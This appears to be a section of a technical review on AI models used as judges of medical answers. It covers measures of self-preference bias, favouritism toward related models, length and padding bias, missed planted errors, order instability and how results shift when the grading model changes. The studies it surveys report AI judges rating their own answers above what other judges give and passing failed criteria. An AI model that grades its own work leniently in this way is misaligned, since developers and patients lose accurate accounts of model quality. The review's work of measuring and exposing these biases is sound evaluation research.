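Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) found that models that were better at recognising their own summaries of news articles also favoured them more. But *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues, 2026) points out that early tests didn't check whether the judges' choices were correct. A model that is far better than its rival should prefer its own answer every time, and those tests would have counted that as bias.

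### Four measures

Suppose four models each answer the man with chest pain, and each then ranks all four answers without knowing who wrote them. Model A's judge ranks A's answer 1st. The other three judges rank the same answer 2nd, 3rd and 4th. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, define Answer Rank Bias as the average rank from the other judges minus the rank from the answer's own judge:

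(2 + 3 + 4) ÷ 3 − 1 = +2

A's judge puts the answer two places higher than the others do. Good writing alone can't explain this gap, because every judge ranks the same text. If all four judges ranked it 1st, the bias would be zero.

Answer Score Bias makes the same comparison with scores. If A's judge gives the answer 4.5 out of 5 and the others give it 4, 3.5 and 3, the bias is 4.5 − 3.5 = +1. Unlike the measure based on ranks, this one is also positive for a judge that scores all answers generously.

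The own-answer win rate is the share of rival answers that a judge ranks below its own. For A's judge it is 3 out of 3, or 100%. The rate doesn't include the other judges' rankings, so a high rate can mean that the answer is good, that the judge is biased, or both.

Pombal and colleagues use a fourth measure, designed for yes-or-no criteria. They take only the criteria that an answer really failed and count how often the judge passes it anyway. This is the overestimation rate, the *f* in the formula for the measured score at the start of this report. The measure divides the judge's rate for its own answers by its average rate for models from other families:

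ratio = *f*(own answers) ÷ *f*(unrelated answers)

If a judge passes 30 of 100 failures in its own answers and 20 of 100 in answers from unrelated models, the ratio of the two rates is 1.5. A judge that is equally lenient to all models has a ratio of 1. Calculating the ratio requires a reference standard that establishes which criteria the answers failed.

### Eight judges and 620 physicians' questions

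Ansari and colleagues at Stanford ran the largest medical test of this kind, with 13,760 judgements. Two models each from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Alibaba's Qwen family answered 620 questions that US physicians had typed into OpenEvidence, a medical search tool, while looking after patients. All eight models then judged every set of answers, shown without names and in random order. Each judge scored each answer from 0 to 5 on accuracy, clinical utility, source quality, verifiability and completeness, then ranked all eight answers by its overall clinical judgement.

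Every judge ranked its own answers higher than the other judges did. The average Answer Rank Bias was +1.22 places out of a possible 7 (95% confidence interval 1.18 to 1.26).

| Judge | Answer Rank Bias | Answer Score Bias | Own-answer win rate | Same answers' win rate with the other judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | +2.94 | +0.32 | 89.5% | 48% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | +2.22 | −0.75 | 93.7% | 62% |
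| Gemini 3.7 Flash | +1.24 | +0.67 | 73.7% | 56% |
| Claude Opus 5 | +0.97 | +0.02 | 99.4% | 86% |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | +0.73 | +0.64 | 30.2% | 20% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | +0.68 | +0.55 | 56.8% | 47% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | +0.65 | −0.09 | 59.8% | 51% |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | +0.32 | 0.00 | 18.8% | 14% |

The last column, which isn't in the paper, gives the gap between the two win rates. It is the paper's Answer Rank Bias divided by 7, because each place higher in a ranking of eight means beating one more of the seven rivals.

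OpenAI's two models had the largest biases, which matters because medical studies use OpenAI's models as judges more than any others. The other judges ranked GPT-5.6 Sol's answers in the middle of the field, at about 4.7 on average, while GPT-5.6 Sol itself ranked them at about 1.7.

The bias hardly changed when Ansari and colleagues varied the set-up. It was +1.26 on a random 100 of the questions when they left out the five criteria. On another 200 questions, they labelled every answer with the model's name, and the bias fell slightly, from +1.24 to +1.15, so hiding the names does not protect against it. The bias was positive in every medical specialty, from +0.91 in radiology to +1.54 in family medicine, but differences of that size between specialties could easily be due to chance.

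The same eight models also played the physician in 200 MedSP1000 cases, with a Mistral model as the patient. The judges ranked the conversations after two, four, six and eight turns. The bias was smaller here, between +0.53 and +0.62, and did not clearly change as the conversations grew longer.

### Why the win rate misleads

Claude Opus 5 ranked its own answers above 99.4% of their rivals. The other seven judges also ranked its answers best, placing them above about 86% of rivals. The 14-percentage-point gap is a better measure of self-preference than the 99.4% win rate, which on its own makes Opus look like the most biased judge in the study. GPT-5.6 Sol gave its own answers a lower win rate, but its gap was 42 points.

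By the same measure, the Qwen models appear not to favour their own answers. Qwen 3.5 122B ranked its own answers below most of their rivals, but the other judges ranked them even lower. As its conversations in the consultations fell from first place at two turns to last at eight, its own-answer win rate fell from 72.6% to 29.9%, but its Answer Rank Bias stayed positive throughout. Opus 5's win rate rose from 51.6% to 88.4% as its conversations improved, although it gave them lower scores than the other judges did.

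The win rate becomes useful when averaged over a complete panel, in which every model judges every answer. Each comparison has one winner and one loser, so eight unbiased judges would pick their own answers 50% of the time on average, however good or bad those answers were. The eight judges here averaged 65%.

Scores can mislead as well. GPT-5.6 Terra scored its own answers 0.75 points lower than the other judges did, but ranked them above 94% of their rivals. We would expect this if Terra grades strictly in general but less strictly on its own answers. Subtracting the judge's deviation on other models' answers corrects for its general strictness, as in the formula for extra leniency in the section on examinations. Ranks matter more when the evaluator is used to choose between candidates. If a system has to score at least 4 out of 5, its developer should worry more about scores, and would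 find Terra too harsh on its own answers.

### What a panel of models can't settle

Answer Rank Bias treats the other judges as neutral, so it overstates a judge's bias when they favour their own answers. If four answers are equally good and three of the four judges always put their own first, a fair fourth judge will rank its own answer 2.5 on average. The other three will rank that answer 3rd on average, which gives the fair judge a bias of +0.5. In the Stanford study, this effect is small on average. The judges' rankings of their own answers averaged 3.43, where a fair panel's would average 4.5, so they favoured their own answers by about 1.07 places rather than the 1.22 given by Answer Rank Bias. The effect could matter more for a judge with a small measured bias, such as Qwen 3.8 27B at +0.32.

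A judge can also be right when the rest of the panel is wrong. Suppose the man with chest pain mentioned an aspirin allergy and only model A took it into account. A's answer leaves out the aspirin, and A's judge ranks it first for that reason. The other three judges don't account for the allergy, so they rank the answer last for omitting a standard treatment. A's judge then gets a bias of +3, the highest possible in a panel of four, even though it ranked the answer correctly.

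The reverse is probably more common. Because of the circularity problem, A's judge may approve a wrong dose in A's answer, but it would also approve that dose in another model's answer. We can't distinguish this from favouritism using the panel's rankings.

The study by Ansari and colleagues shows clearly that the choice of judge changes the ranking in a predictable direction, but not how much of that change is error. Physicians could determine that, but the study was published before its blinded physician review was complete. Each model also wrote only one answer per question, and each judge ran only once per condition.

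### Self-preference with yes-or-no criteria

Pombal and colleagues tested whether precise criteria prevent favouritism, using twelve models and two non-medical benchmarks where a program can check every criterion. IFEval has instructions such as "no commas", and LiveCodeBench has programming problems with automatic tests.

The bias persisted. On LiveCodeBench, eight of the twelve judges had ratios clearly above 1. GPT-5's ratio was 20, because it wrongly passed 38% of the tests its own programs had failed but only 1.9% of those that unrelated models' programs had failed. It was also the most accurate judge, with 97% of its verdicts correct. On IFEval, eleven judges had ratios above 1, but only two were clearly above 1.

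HealthBench has no program that can check its criteria. Pombal and colleagues used the majority vote of five large models from different families as the reference, so the results describe disagreement with other models, as in the Stanford study. These are five of the twelve judges:

| Judge | Own failures passed | Unrelated failures passed | Ratio | Shift in own score (points out of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
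| GPT-5 | 8.3% | 5.4% | 1.54 | +4.6 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 56.1% | 48.4% | 1.16 | +10.9 |
| GPT-oss-120B | 8.4% | 8.4% | 1.00 | −1.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3.1% | 3.3% | 0.93 | +1.5 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 17.0% | 24.1% | 0.71 | −0.2 |

The last column shows how far the judge's score for its own model exceeds the reference score, after subtracting the judge's average deviation across all twelve models. A bonus of 4.6 points could easily change the order of leading models. Four judges from the Llama and Qwen families also overrated Gemma's answers, by 3 to 5 points, so self-preference probably doesn't explain all of its 10.9-point bonus.

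Reports of the ratio should include the two rates behind it, because the ratio alone doesn't show how often a judge misses failures. GPT-5 has the highest ratio in the table, but it misses far fewer failures than Gemma 3 4B, which passes about half of every model's failed answers.

Half of the judges had HealthBench ratios of 1 or less. However, these ratios understate the bias, because models from each judge's own family vote on the reference. When Pombal and colleagues rebuilt the reference without OpenAI's models, the ratio rose from 1.00 to 1.26 for GPT-oss-120B and from 1.54 to 1.67 for GPT-5. The two Claude models and the two Llama models stayed below 1.

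Judges' bias towards their own answers varied with the conversation's theme and the type of criterion. When a judge marked its own answer, the odds of an undeserved pass rose about 2.2 times as much in conversations about emergency referrals as in conversations without a theme. For the communication theme the estimate was 6.5 times, but the interval ran from about 1.1 to 38. Negative criteria had a clear but small effect of about 8%. An undeserved pass on a negative criterion means the judge overlooked the harm. The chest-pain reply that let the man cancel his ambulance involved both a negative criterion and an emergency.

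Pombal and colleagues also combined the five large judges into a jury that decides by majority. On LiveCodeBench, this cut the ratio for GPT-5's programs from 20 to 4.2 and for Claude Sonnet's from 1.78 to 1.29. On IFEval, the improvements were small enough to be due to chance. A majority vote can't correct an error that most of the judges make. The five judges agreed more often than expected by chance even on criteria that every candidate had failed, where judges who agree to pass an answer are making the same mistake.

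### Do rubrics help?

Ansari and colleagues conclude from their own results and Pombal's that rubric design isn't an effective way to control self-preference. This conclusion goes further than the evidence, because "rubric" means something different in each study.

The rubric in the Stanford study had five broad headings, such as clinical utility. The judge saw all eight answers together and could ignore its own scores when it ranked them. Removing the headings barely changed the task, and the rankings made with and without them agreed on the better of two answers 91.5% of the time. This shows that adding broad headings to a ranking task has little effect on the result.

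Pombal and colleagues compared grading formats on IFEval. Judges favoured their own answers much more when comparing two answers than when marking one answer against yes-or-no criteria, and direct scoring was about as biased as marking against criteria. They suggest that a judge recognises its own answer more easily when another model's answer is next to it. Marking answers one at a time therefore seems to reduce the bias, but precise criteria alone don't remove it. Nobody has yet run the comparison that would matter most for medicine, which would use the same clinical answers throughout, specific criteria written by physicians, and physicians' verdicts as the reference.

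### Models from the same family

Switching from one OpenAI judge to another can stop a model from grading its own answers, but the new judge may still favour answers from its own family. Ansari and colleagues found that judges ranked the two answers from their own family an average of 1.27 places higher than judges from other families did. They warn that this average includes each model's judgement of its own answer, so it can't show whether judges also favour the other model in their family.

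Combined with the main result, though, it allows an estimate. Let *s* be the number of places by which a judge lifts its own answer, and *t* the number by which it lifts its relative's, both compared with judges from other families. The family figure is the average of the two. The main figure compares a judge with seven others, one of which is the relative:

(*s* + *t*) ÷ 2 = 1.27

*s* − *t* ÷ 7 = 1.22

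On average, a model favours itself by about 1.4 places (*s*), and a related model favours it by nearly as much, about 1.2 places (*t*). The HealthBench results show a similar pattern, with GPT-5's ratio at 1.54 for itself and 1.37 for GPT-oss-120B.

*Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) studied only whether judges favour answers from their own model family, with no judge marking its own answers. Judges from four older open-weight families (Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5) compared answers to 194 general, non-medical prompts. The obvious measure of bias is how much more often a judge picks its own family's answers than other families' answers. By that measure, Qwen was heavily biased (+16 points) and Yi was not (−0.4), but the figures had a correlation of 0.95 with the quality of the families' answers.

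When Awuni and colleagues compared different judges on the same answers, they found that Qwen and Yi were equally biased. The Qwen judge gave Qwen's answers 62% support, while the other judges gave them 54%. For Yi, the figures were 50% and 42%. All four model families favoured their own answers, by 3.4 to 8.4 points. Adding human verdicts on quality to the analysis, for the pairs where two human raters agreed, made no real difference.

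### Judges that mark themselves down

Not every model favours its own answers. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, tested for this bias using pairs of equally good answers. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 20 other models' answers to 100 general questions, and two answers counted as equal if their scores were within 0.25 points out of 10. Each of the 20 models then judged pairs containing its own answer, in both orders. The bias is the share of pairs in which the model chose its own answer in both orders, minus the share in which it chose a given answer in both orders when neither answer was its own.

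Eight models favoured their own answers, nine favoured other models' answers and three were close to neutral. LongCat-Flash-Chat, from the Chinese company Meituan, chose its own answer in 74% of pairs, compared with a baseline of 43%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose its own in 19%, compared with a baseline of 42%. Models that were good at spotting a clearly better answer were not reliably less biased.

All eight judges in the Stanford study favoured their own answers, but only eight of the 20 in Yang and colleagues' study did. This may be because the Stanford study used newer models and medical questions. Its measure, Answer Rank Bias, also gives a fair judge a positive score when the other judges are biased. Yang and colleagues relied on GPT-5 and Gemini to decide which pairs of answers were equally good, although human experts agreed with that sorting in about 80% of deliberately difficult cases.

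Some results recur across methods. Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed no self-preference on HealthBench either, though it did on LiveCodeBench. Llama judges tend to score their own answers neutrally or harshly on both HealthBench and general questions. *Play Favorites* (Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues, 2025), which used human raters to measure quality, found that Llama 3 8B underrated its own answers while GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet overrated theirs. The German study by Philipp and colleagues found evaluator bias in most, but not all, of its paired comparisons. The bias depends on both the judge and the kind of task, so anyone who relies on an evaluator has to measure its bias on the kind of task it will grade.

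### Where the preference comes from

A judge may recognise its own writing. Pombal and colleagues asked nine judges to guess whether they had written each answer. On LiveCodeBench, the overestimation ratio was 1.88 for programs the judges recognised as their own and 0.72 for those they didn't. On HealthBench, the ratios were 1.01 and 0.78, so judges were less harsh on answers they recognised but hardly favoured them. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) found that labelling an answer as the judge's own or as another's biased the verdict in both directions.

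Yet the names in the Stanford study slightly weakened the bias. One possible reason for the difference is that a model may not connect a product name with itself, whereas "your answer" clearly refers to it. Alvarez-Arenas, Jimenez-Carretero and colleagues (2026), in *The Unreliable Judges*, also found that language models preferred AI answers to those of human experts even though they couldn't reliably tell which was which. The bias doesn't seem to require recognition that a model can report when asked.

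Judges may also favour their own family's answers because the wording is familiar. A language model assigns a probability to each successive piece of a text, and these probabilities measure how predictable the text is to that model. Awuni and colleagues found that judges assigned about twice the probability per piece to answers from their own family as to answers from other families. Accounting for this difference reduced the estimated family preference by 61%. That is a strong association, but predictable wording could occur alongside something else that raises the score, such as the judge and the answering model having similar criteria for what a good answer contains.

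Other tests suggest that familiarity matters less. On HealthBench, Pombal and colleagues found a slight self-preference (a ratio of 1.03) even when they compared only the answers that were most predictable to each judge. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, the judges rated selections instead of free text, which removed each model's writing style. Each judge's own selections should still have been the most familiar to it, but the self-preference was no longer significant after the analysis accounted for quality and each judge's severity.

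Judges generally rank longer answers higher, and in the Stanford study an answer twice as long ranked 1.31 places higher. This can produce self-preference only if the model judging its own answers rewards length more than the other judges do. The evidence for that is inconsistent, since models favoured their own unusually long answers less on the physicians' questions but more in the consultations. Controlling for length left Spiliopoulou and colleagues' estimates virtually unchanged.

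The remaining explanation is shared style and standards, which Ansari and colleagues consider the most likely. A model trained to hedge, use headings or cite guidelines before giving advice will write that way, and may give higher grades to answers that do the same. The strong preference for answers from related models fits this explanation well, but it would fit equally well if the models had learned the same medical claims. The difference matters because a patient could be harmed if both models have learned the same wrong dose of labetalol, but not if they both prefer headings.

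### Favouritism, or a question the judge can't answer?

Roytburg and colleagues raise a more basic objection. Researchers usually test for self-preference on questions that the judge itself answered wrongly. But a judge that got a question wrong may not be able to tell which answer is right, so it will sometimes pick its own by accident.

One proposed control uses questions that the judge answered wrongly. It measures how likely the judge is to choose its own wrong answer over a correct one, then repeats the comparison with another model's wrong answer to the same question. Only the difference between the two probabilities counts as self-preference. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, Qwen 2.5 7B chose its own wrong answers with a probability of 52.8% and other models' wrong answers with a probability of 42.5%, so its self-preference was 10.3 percentage points.

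Roytburg and colleagues applied this control to four earlier studies, with 37,448 comparisons in all. It accounted for an average of 89.6% of the bias those studies would have reported, and only about half of the results remained statistically significant. On the news summaries that Panickssery, Bowman and Feng had used, the bias disappeared. GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 were 18 to 23 points less likely to choose their own inferior summary than another model's.

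The objection applies to part of the Stanford study. A judge that ranked answers at random would place its own at 4.5 on average. The other judges placed Qwen 3.5 122B's answers at about 6.6, so if that model ranked at random, its Answer Rank Bias would be +2.1 without any favouritism. Its actual bias of +0.73 could come from unreliable ranking alone. This could be tested by checking whether it also ranks an unrelated model's weak answers higher than the other judges do, but the only other answers near the bottom came from a related model.

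Random ranking can't explain the GPT results. The other judges placed GPT-5.6 Sol's answers close to the middle, so chance would have moved them by about 0.2 places, but they moved by 2.94. Claude Opus 5's answers were near the top, so unreliable ranking would lower its measured bias, and the true bias may be larger than +0.97.

Pombal and colleagues' results also hold under a similar control, at least for GPT-5. They compared it with Claude Sonnet 4.5 using only tests that both models' programs had failed. GPT-5 was still 5.5 times as likely to pass its own. On HealthBench criteria that both had failed according to the models' majority vote, the ratio was 1.46. When the effect is weaker, the result can depend on which models are used for comparison. Qwen 3 235B had a HealthBench ratio of 1.12 against all unrelated models and 0.95 against those of similar quality.

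More reasoning doesn't reliably reduce self-preference, which suggests that difficulty isn't the whole explanation. When Pombal and colleagues let GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 reason for longer on IFEval, accuracy barely changed and self-preference didn't fall. Roytburg and colleagues found that step-by-step reasoning reduced self-preference for some models and increased it for others.

### Running the test with physicians' marks

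Most of these difficulties come from using models to judge how good an answer is. Anyone who already has a physician reference standard can avoid them by making sure it includes answers from the evaluator's own model, a related model, and several unrelated models, at least one of which is about as good as the evaluator's own. Without that last model, it would be hard to answer Roytburg and colleagues' objection.

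For scores on a scale, Spiliopoulou and colleagues provide a suitable method. They fit a regression of this form, simplified here:

evaluator's score = severity + *β* × human score + *γ* (own answers only) + *λ* (relatives' answers only)

*Severity* measures the evaluator's general harshness or leniency, and *β* measures how closely it follows the human raters. *γ* is the bonus it gives its own answers, and *λ* is the bonus it gives answers from related models. In their example, severity is zero, *β* is 0.8 and *γ* is 0.25. An answer that people rate at 0.5 then gets 0.65 if the evaluator wrote it and 0.40 if it didn't.

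This does better than *CLExEval* (2026), which subtracts the average score given by other models and reports +0.096 for HuatuoGPT-o1-8B, a medical model. Without a term for severity, that figure could just mean that HuatuoGPT gives high scores in general. Spiliopoulou and colleagues acknowledge that the regression can also mislead. If the evaluator scores long answers higher, physicians don't, and the evaluator's own model writes long answers, *γ* will include the effect of length. The candidate still gets an undeserved advantage, but a different remedy may be needed.

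For yes-or-no criteria, the overestimation ratio can be calculated with physicians' verdicts instead of those of a majority of models. An 80% chance of detecting a difference between 30% and 20% requires about 300 failed criteria from the evaluator's own model and 300 from unrelated ones. Detecting a difference like GPT-5's on HealthBench, 8.3% against 5.4%, would require about 1,200 of each, and more if many come from the same cases. GPT-5 fails roughly a quarter of the criteria there, so physicians would have to give nearly 5,000 verdicts on its answers alone. A smaller study that finds no self-preference may have been too small to detect it. If time is limited, emergency cases should come first, because favouritism did more damage there on HealthBench and is most dangerous to patients in an emergency.

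## Other errors and the tests that expose them

An evaluator that treats every model fairly can still score answers badly. It may reward long answers, overlook a dangerous dose or change its verdict when the order of two answers is reversed. Testers can expose most of these errors by changing one feature of a case or an answer, where they know how the change should affect the score, and having the evaluator score both versions.

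### Length

A long, careful reply about a child's fever deserves no credit if it is given to the man with chest pain. *The Unreliable Judges*, the study of 71 human experts and six language models, tested mismatches like this by shuffling the answers so that they no longer belonged to their questions. Long answers kept their high scores from the AI evaluators, while short answers did not.

The evaluators also seemed to have a length bias. They gave correctly matched answers higher scores when the answers were longer and had a more varied vocabulary, but the experts didn't. The researchers then adjusted the evaluators' internal activations, the numbers a model computes as it reads, and concluded that length was a major cause of the evaluators' preference for AI answers over human ones. Length explained little of the self-preference in the previous section, but there the evaluators were mostly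 choosing among AI answers, which probably differ less in length than an AI answer and a busy expert's.

A mismatched answer is an extreme case, so an evaluator that passes this test may still favour long answers that are on topic. A subtler test pads one of two answers with a harmless, generic passage, which should never make that answer win. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) ran this test on general, non-medical questions in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*. Every judge was biased towards padding, but stronger judges were less biased. The measured bias was 0.55 for the smallest judge, Qwen3 1.7B, and about 0.13 for several versions of the much stronger MiniMax M2.

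Longer answers still have an advantage when they are graded against a rubric. Theimer-Lienhard, El Guedj and colleagues (2026) gave several open models extra medical training in *MeditronFO*. One of them, the Swiss model Apertus-70B, went from 3,250 to 5,061 characters per answer on HealthBench, and its score rose from 39.4% to 49.3%. The researchers applied OpenAI's length adjustment, which subtracts 1.47 points for every 500 characters above 2,000 and adds points for answers shorter than that. The gain shrank from about 10 points to less than 5.

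A longer answer can meet more of the rubric's criteria, so the adjustment doesn't prove that the evaluator gave 5 undeserved points. Physicians would have to mark a sample of the long and short answers to settle that. If they give the long answers the same extra credit as the evaluator does, the evaluator is applying the rubric correctly, and any problem is in the rubric.

### Missed harm

The most direct test for missed harm is to plant one error in a reply that physicians approve of, for example by doubling the first dose of labetalol or adding that the man can cancel the ambulance if the pain eases. A physician confirms that the change is harmful, and the evaluator grades both versions in separate sessions. The detection rate is the share of pairs in which the evaluator marks the altered version down for the planted error. If the evaluator uses a rubric, at least one criterion has to cover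 the error, because otherwise a missed error shows only a gap in the rubric.

Planted errors can be more obvious than natural ones, so it helps to include answers that failed without being altered. *CLExEval* collected 142 of these from two models' attempts to diagnose rare diseases. Its panel of two physicians and two senior medical interns had scored each one 0.25 or lower on a scale from 0 to 1. Four evaluators then scored the same answers, given the full case, the rubric and the correct diagnosis, and a score of 0.75 or more counted as a pass.

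| Evaluator | Failed answers marked | Passed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 142 | 47.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B | 141 | 56.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 142 | 88.7% |
| HuatuoGPT-o1-8B | 138 | 100% |

The strictest evaluator passed nearly half of the bad answers, and the only one with specialist medical training passed all of them. These evaluators are small or old models, and a current one would probably do much better. The test also needs to measure the pass rate for good answers, because an evaluator that rejected everything would get a perfect 0% on the bad ones.

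The evaluators read the candidate's reasoning as well as its conclusion, which may have contributed. In one case, the reasoning mentioned signs of a blockage at the outlet of a newborn's stomach, but the final answer put the blockage in the small intestine. The experts gave the diagnosis 0, and the automated judges gave it full marks. When GPT-4o-mini was the candidate, the correct diagnosis appeared somewhere in its reasoning in 68.6% of the 86 cases it got wrong, so an evaluator that searches the whole text will often find it. Marking only what the patient or clinician would see avoids this problem.

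Newer evaluators also miss errors. When Theimer-Lienhard and colleagues used Gemini 3.6 Flash and Gemma 4 31B to screen their training data, the two models found only three of six factual errors and one of four hallucinations. Ten errors are too few to estimate a detection rate reliably.

The same project compared Gemma with clinicians who had chosen the better of two answers on several criteria. On pairs where the clinicians agreed, Gemma's kappa was between 0.57 and 0.61 for four criteria, such as clinical soundness, but only 0.31 for safety. The researchers note that this is close to the clinicians' kappa with one another on safety, which was 0.306. However, the comparison favors Gemma because the clinicians' figure includes the pairs they disagreed on. Gemma's kappa for safety was 0.20 when it was compared with each clinician's verdict separately.

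### Overconfidence

An evaluator that must return "met" or "not met" will do so even when it has no good basis for either. Adding a "cannot tell" verdict tests whether it can identify those cases. In the German study, physicians abstained more often on harder questions, and a good evaluator should do the same.

The number of abstentions doesn't show whether the option to abstain has made an evaluator's verdicts more reliable. Suppose an evaluator makes 150 errors in 1,000 verdicts, then abstains on 100 of the same items when given the option. If it had been wrong on 60 of those 100, 90 errors remain in 900 verdicts, and the error rate falls from 15% to 10%. If it abstains at random, it will have been wrong on only about 15 of the 100, and the error rate stays at about 15%.

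In a related example from Theimer-Lienhard and colleagues, evaluators could declare two answers equal. Gemma judged 576 pairs in both orders, calling a tie on 16 pairs in one order and 12 in the other. When the researchers also counted every verdict that changed with the order as a tie, the total rose to 61. So on at least 33 pairs (61 − 16 − 12), Gemma picked a different winner after the swap, even though it could have called the answers equal.

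Removing information is another way to test for overconfidence. *CLExEval* did this to candidates by deleting the strongest clues from each case, one level at a time. GPT-4o-mini's diagnostic accuracy fell from 95.0% with the full case to 32.5% with the fewest clues, yet experts still rated its communication 0.88 out of 1 at that last level. The same method would work on an evaluator. For example, if the criterion is that the dose suits the patient's kidney function, deleting the kidney results from the case changes the right verdict to "cannot tell", and an evaluator that still returns "met" is overconfident.

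### Language and setting

Validating an evaluator in English provides little assurance that it works in other languages. In the Rwandan study, the judges did worse in Kinyarwanda. To run such a test, bilingual physicians and the evaluator mark the same answers in both languages. If the evaluator's kappa with physicians falls from 0.70 to 0.50 while the physicians' agreement with one another falls only from 0.72 to 0.70, most of the loss comes from the evaluator. Without the physicians' figures, the drop could also mean that the answers were harder for everyone to mark in the new language.

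Evaluators also need checking in French, which has far more written text for a model to learn from. *Who Judges the Judge?* (Belmadani, El Khettari and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could tell if an answer to an open medical question in French meant the same as the expected one. MedGemma-27B (a medical model) and Qwen-80B agreed with experts most, ahead of GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. So the best-known model isn't always the best evaluator for a given language and task.

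Agreement with the experts also varied substantially depending on which model wrote the answers. This is probably not limited to French, since Theimer-Lienhard and colleagues found something similar on their comparison platform. Gemma's kappa with clinicians was 0.45 on pairs that included an answer from an earlier Meditron model and 0.27 on pairs that included one from Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The clinicians' agreement with one another varied less, from 0.28 to 0.37 across eight models. An evaluator whose accuracy depends on which model wrote the answer can rank candidates incorrectly, so the reference standard should include answers from every candidate, and the report should give agreement for each one.

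Belmadani and colleagues also trained a small model, Phi-3.5-mini, as an evaluator. Training on only 184 examples significantly improved its marking and made it less dependent on who had written the answer.

A change of setting can cause errors even when the language stays the same. Before generating training data, Theimer-Lienhard and colleagues showed their instructions to four clinicians. The clinicians had them narrow an instruction to avoid "outdated" treatments, because an older treatment may be the right one where resources are scarce. An evaluator with the original instruction could mark down correct advice from a nurse in a rural clinic, and physicians who work in such clinics would be the most likely to notice.

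### Order and instability

When an evaluator compares two answers, swapping their order should not change the winner. Yang, Hou and Yang tested this on 419 pairs from LLMBar, a general benchmark in which one answer follows the instructions better and the other is often more polished. Qwen3 1.7B changed 32.0% of its verdicts and MiniMax-M2.7 changed 14.7%. When one answer is better, a changed verdict must be wrong in one of the two orders. The swap therefore shows, without human marks, that at least 7% of MiniMax-M2.7's verdicts across both orders were wrong.

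The rate also depends on how close the two answers are. One evaluator in the *MeditronFO* study, Muse-Glimmer-30B, changed its verdict on 11% to 65% of questions, depending on which two models it was comparing. A low rate on an easy comparison may not hold for two strong models, which are usually the ones a developer wants to rank.

Rubric marking usually deals with one answer at a time, so there are no answers to swap. The closest equivalent is to change something else that shouldn't affect the result. In the French examination study, a more relaxed instruction changed many of GPT-4o's verdicts. *Same Judgement, Different Scores* (2026) changed only the numerical scale and kept the judge, the criteria and the answers fixed. The scores differed even after the researchers converted them to a common range. A team that validates an evaluator on a scale of 1 to 5 should therefore not switch to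 1 to 10 afterwards.

Having a model grade the same answers repeatedly shows how much its verdicts vary at random. In *Rating Roulette*, Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025) ran three open models three times each on general benchmarks. Qwen3 32B was the most consistent on MT-Bench, but it gave the same verdict in all three runs on only 61.3% of comparisons. Norman and colleagues, by contrast, found that Qwen 3 8B was almost perfectly repeatable on that benchmark. The settings probably explain much of the difference, because Haldar and Hockenmaier left the models' random sampling on.

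Switching off sampling makes an evaluator repeatable but no more accurate. In a test of whether summaries were faithful to their source, Qwen3 32B scored 79.2% without sampling and an average of 79.4% with it. *The Unreliable Judges* found that using a company's API and processing many requests as a batch both made scores more random, so the repeat test should use the same set-up as the real evaluation.

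### When the evaluator changes and the answers don't

Developers regularly replace an evaluator with a newer, cheaper or open one. Having both mark the same answers shows how the replacement changes the scores.

Theimer-Lienhard and colleagues used Gemma 4 31B instead of GPT-4.1 to mark HealthBench answers. For one candidate, gpt-oss-120b, they could compare their scores with OpenAI's. They also had a third model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, mark their set of answers. HealthBench Hard is a subset of 1,000 difficult conversations, and HealthBench Consensus uses only the 34 general criteria.

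| Grader | Full | Hard | Consensus |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 (OpenAI's own test) | 53.0% | 22.8% | 90.6% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 59.9% | 34.4% | 84.2% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 69.3% | 50.2% | 90.1% |

Gemma and Qwen graded the same answers, but their scores differed by 9 points on the full set and 16 on the hard one. OpenAI's figures come from a separate run of the candidate, so the comparison with GPT-4.1 is less exact. But the candidate was on its lowest reasoning setting in both tests, and Gemma's score for it is higher than OpenAI's score for the highest setting (57.6%). The grader therefore probably caused most of the gap.

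Gemma was more lenient than GPT-4.1 overall but stricter on the general criteria. Theimer-Lienhard and colleagues point out that no single correction can turn one grader's scores into the other's.

The usual validation would not have revealed this. On HealthBench's physician judgements, Gemma reached a macro-F1 of 0.698, compared with 0.672 for the physicians and 0.709 for GPT-4.1 in OpenAI's test. By this standard both graders are about as good as a physician, but their scores for the same candidate differ by 7 points. Physicians would have to mark a sample of the case-specific criteria, which this validation leaves out, to establish which grader is more accurate.

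*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) compared Qwen3-30B-A3B with a panel of three leading models as graders of medical answers. Qwen3-30B-A3B passed a criterion that the panel's majority rejected in 37.1% of all verdicts, and rejected one that the majority passed in only 1.0%. The HealthBench scores it gives are therefore probably much too high.

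Changing the evaluator can also reverse a conclusion. Theimer-Lienhard and colleagues used three evaluators to test whether their medical training had improved EuroLLM-9B, a European open model. On the same answers, the trained version won 70.7% of comparisons when judged by Muse-Glimmer-30B, 50.5% when judged by Gemma and 34.2% when judged by Qwen3.8-27B.

### A controlled comparison in vascular medicine

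In *Systematic Scoring Differences in Large Language Model–Based Clinical Benchmarking Reveal Evaluator-Dependent Divergence*, Dinc and Ardic (2026) had four models each recommend treatment for 40 invented patients with diseased blood vessels. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4o both graded every answer on the same six criteria, each worth 0 to 2 points, so each grader could give a model at most 480 points.

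| Candidate | Marked by Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Marked by GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 455 | 409 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 441 | 446 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 431 | 273 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 270 | 301 |

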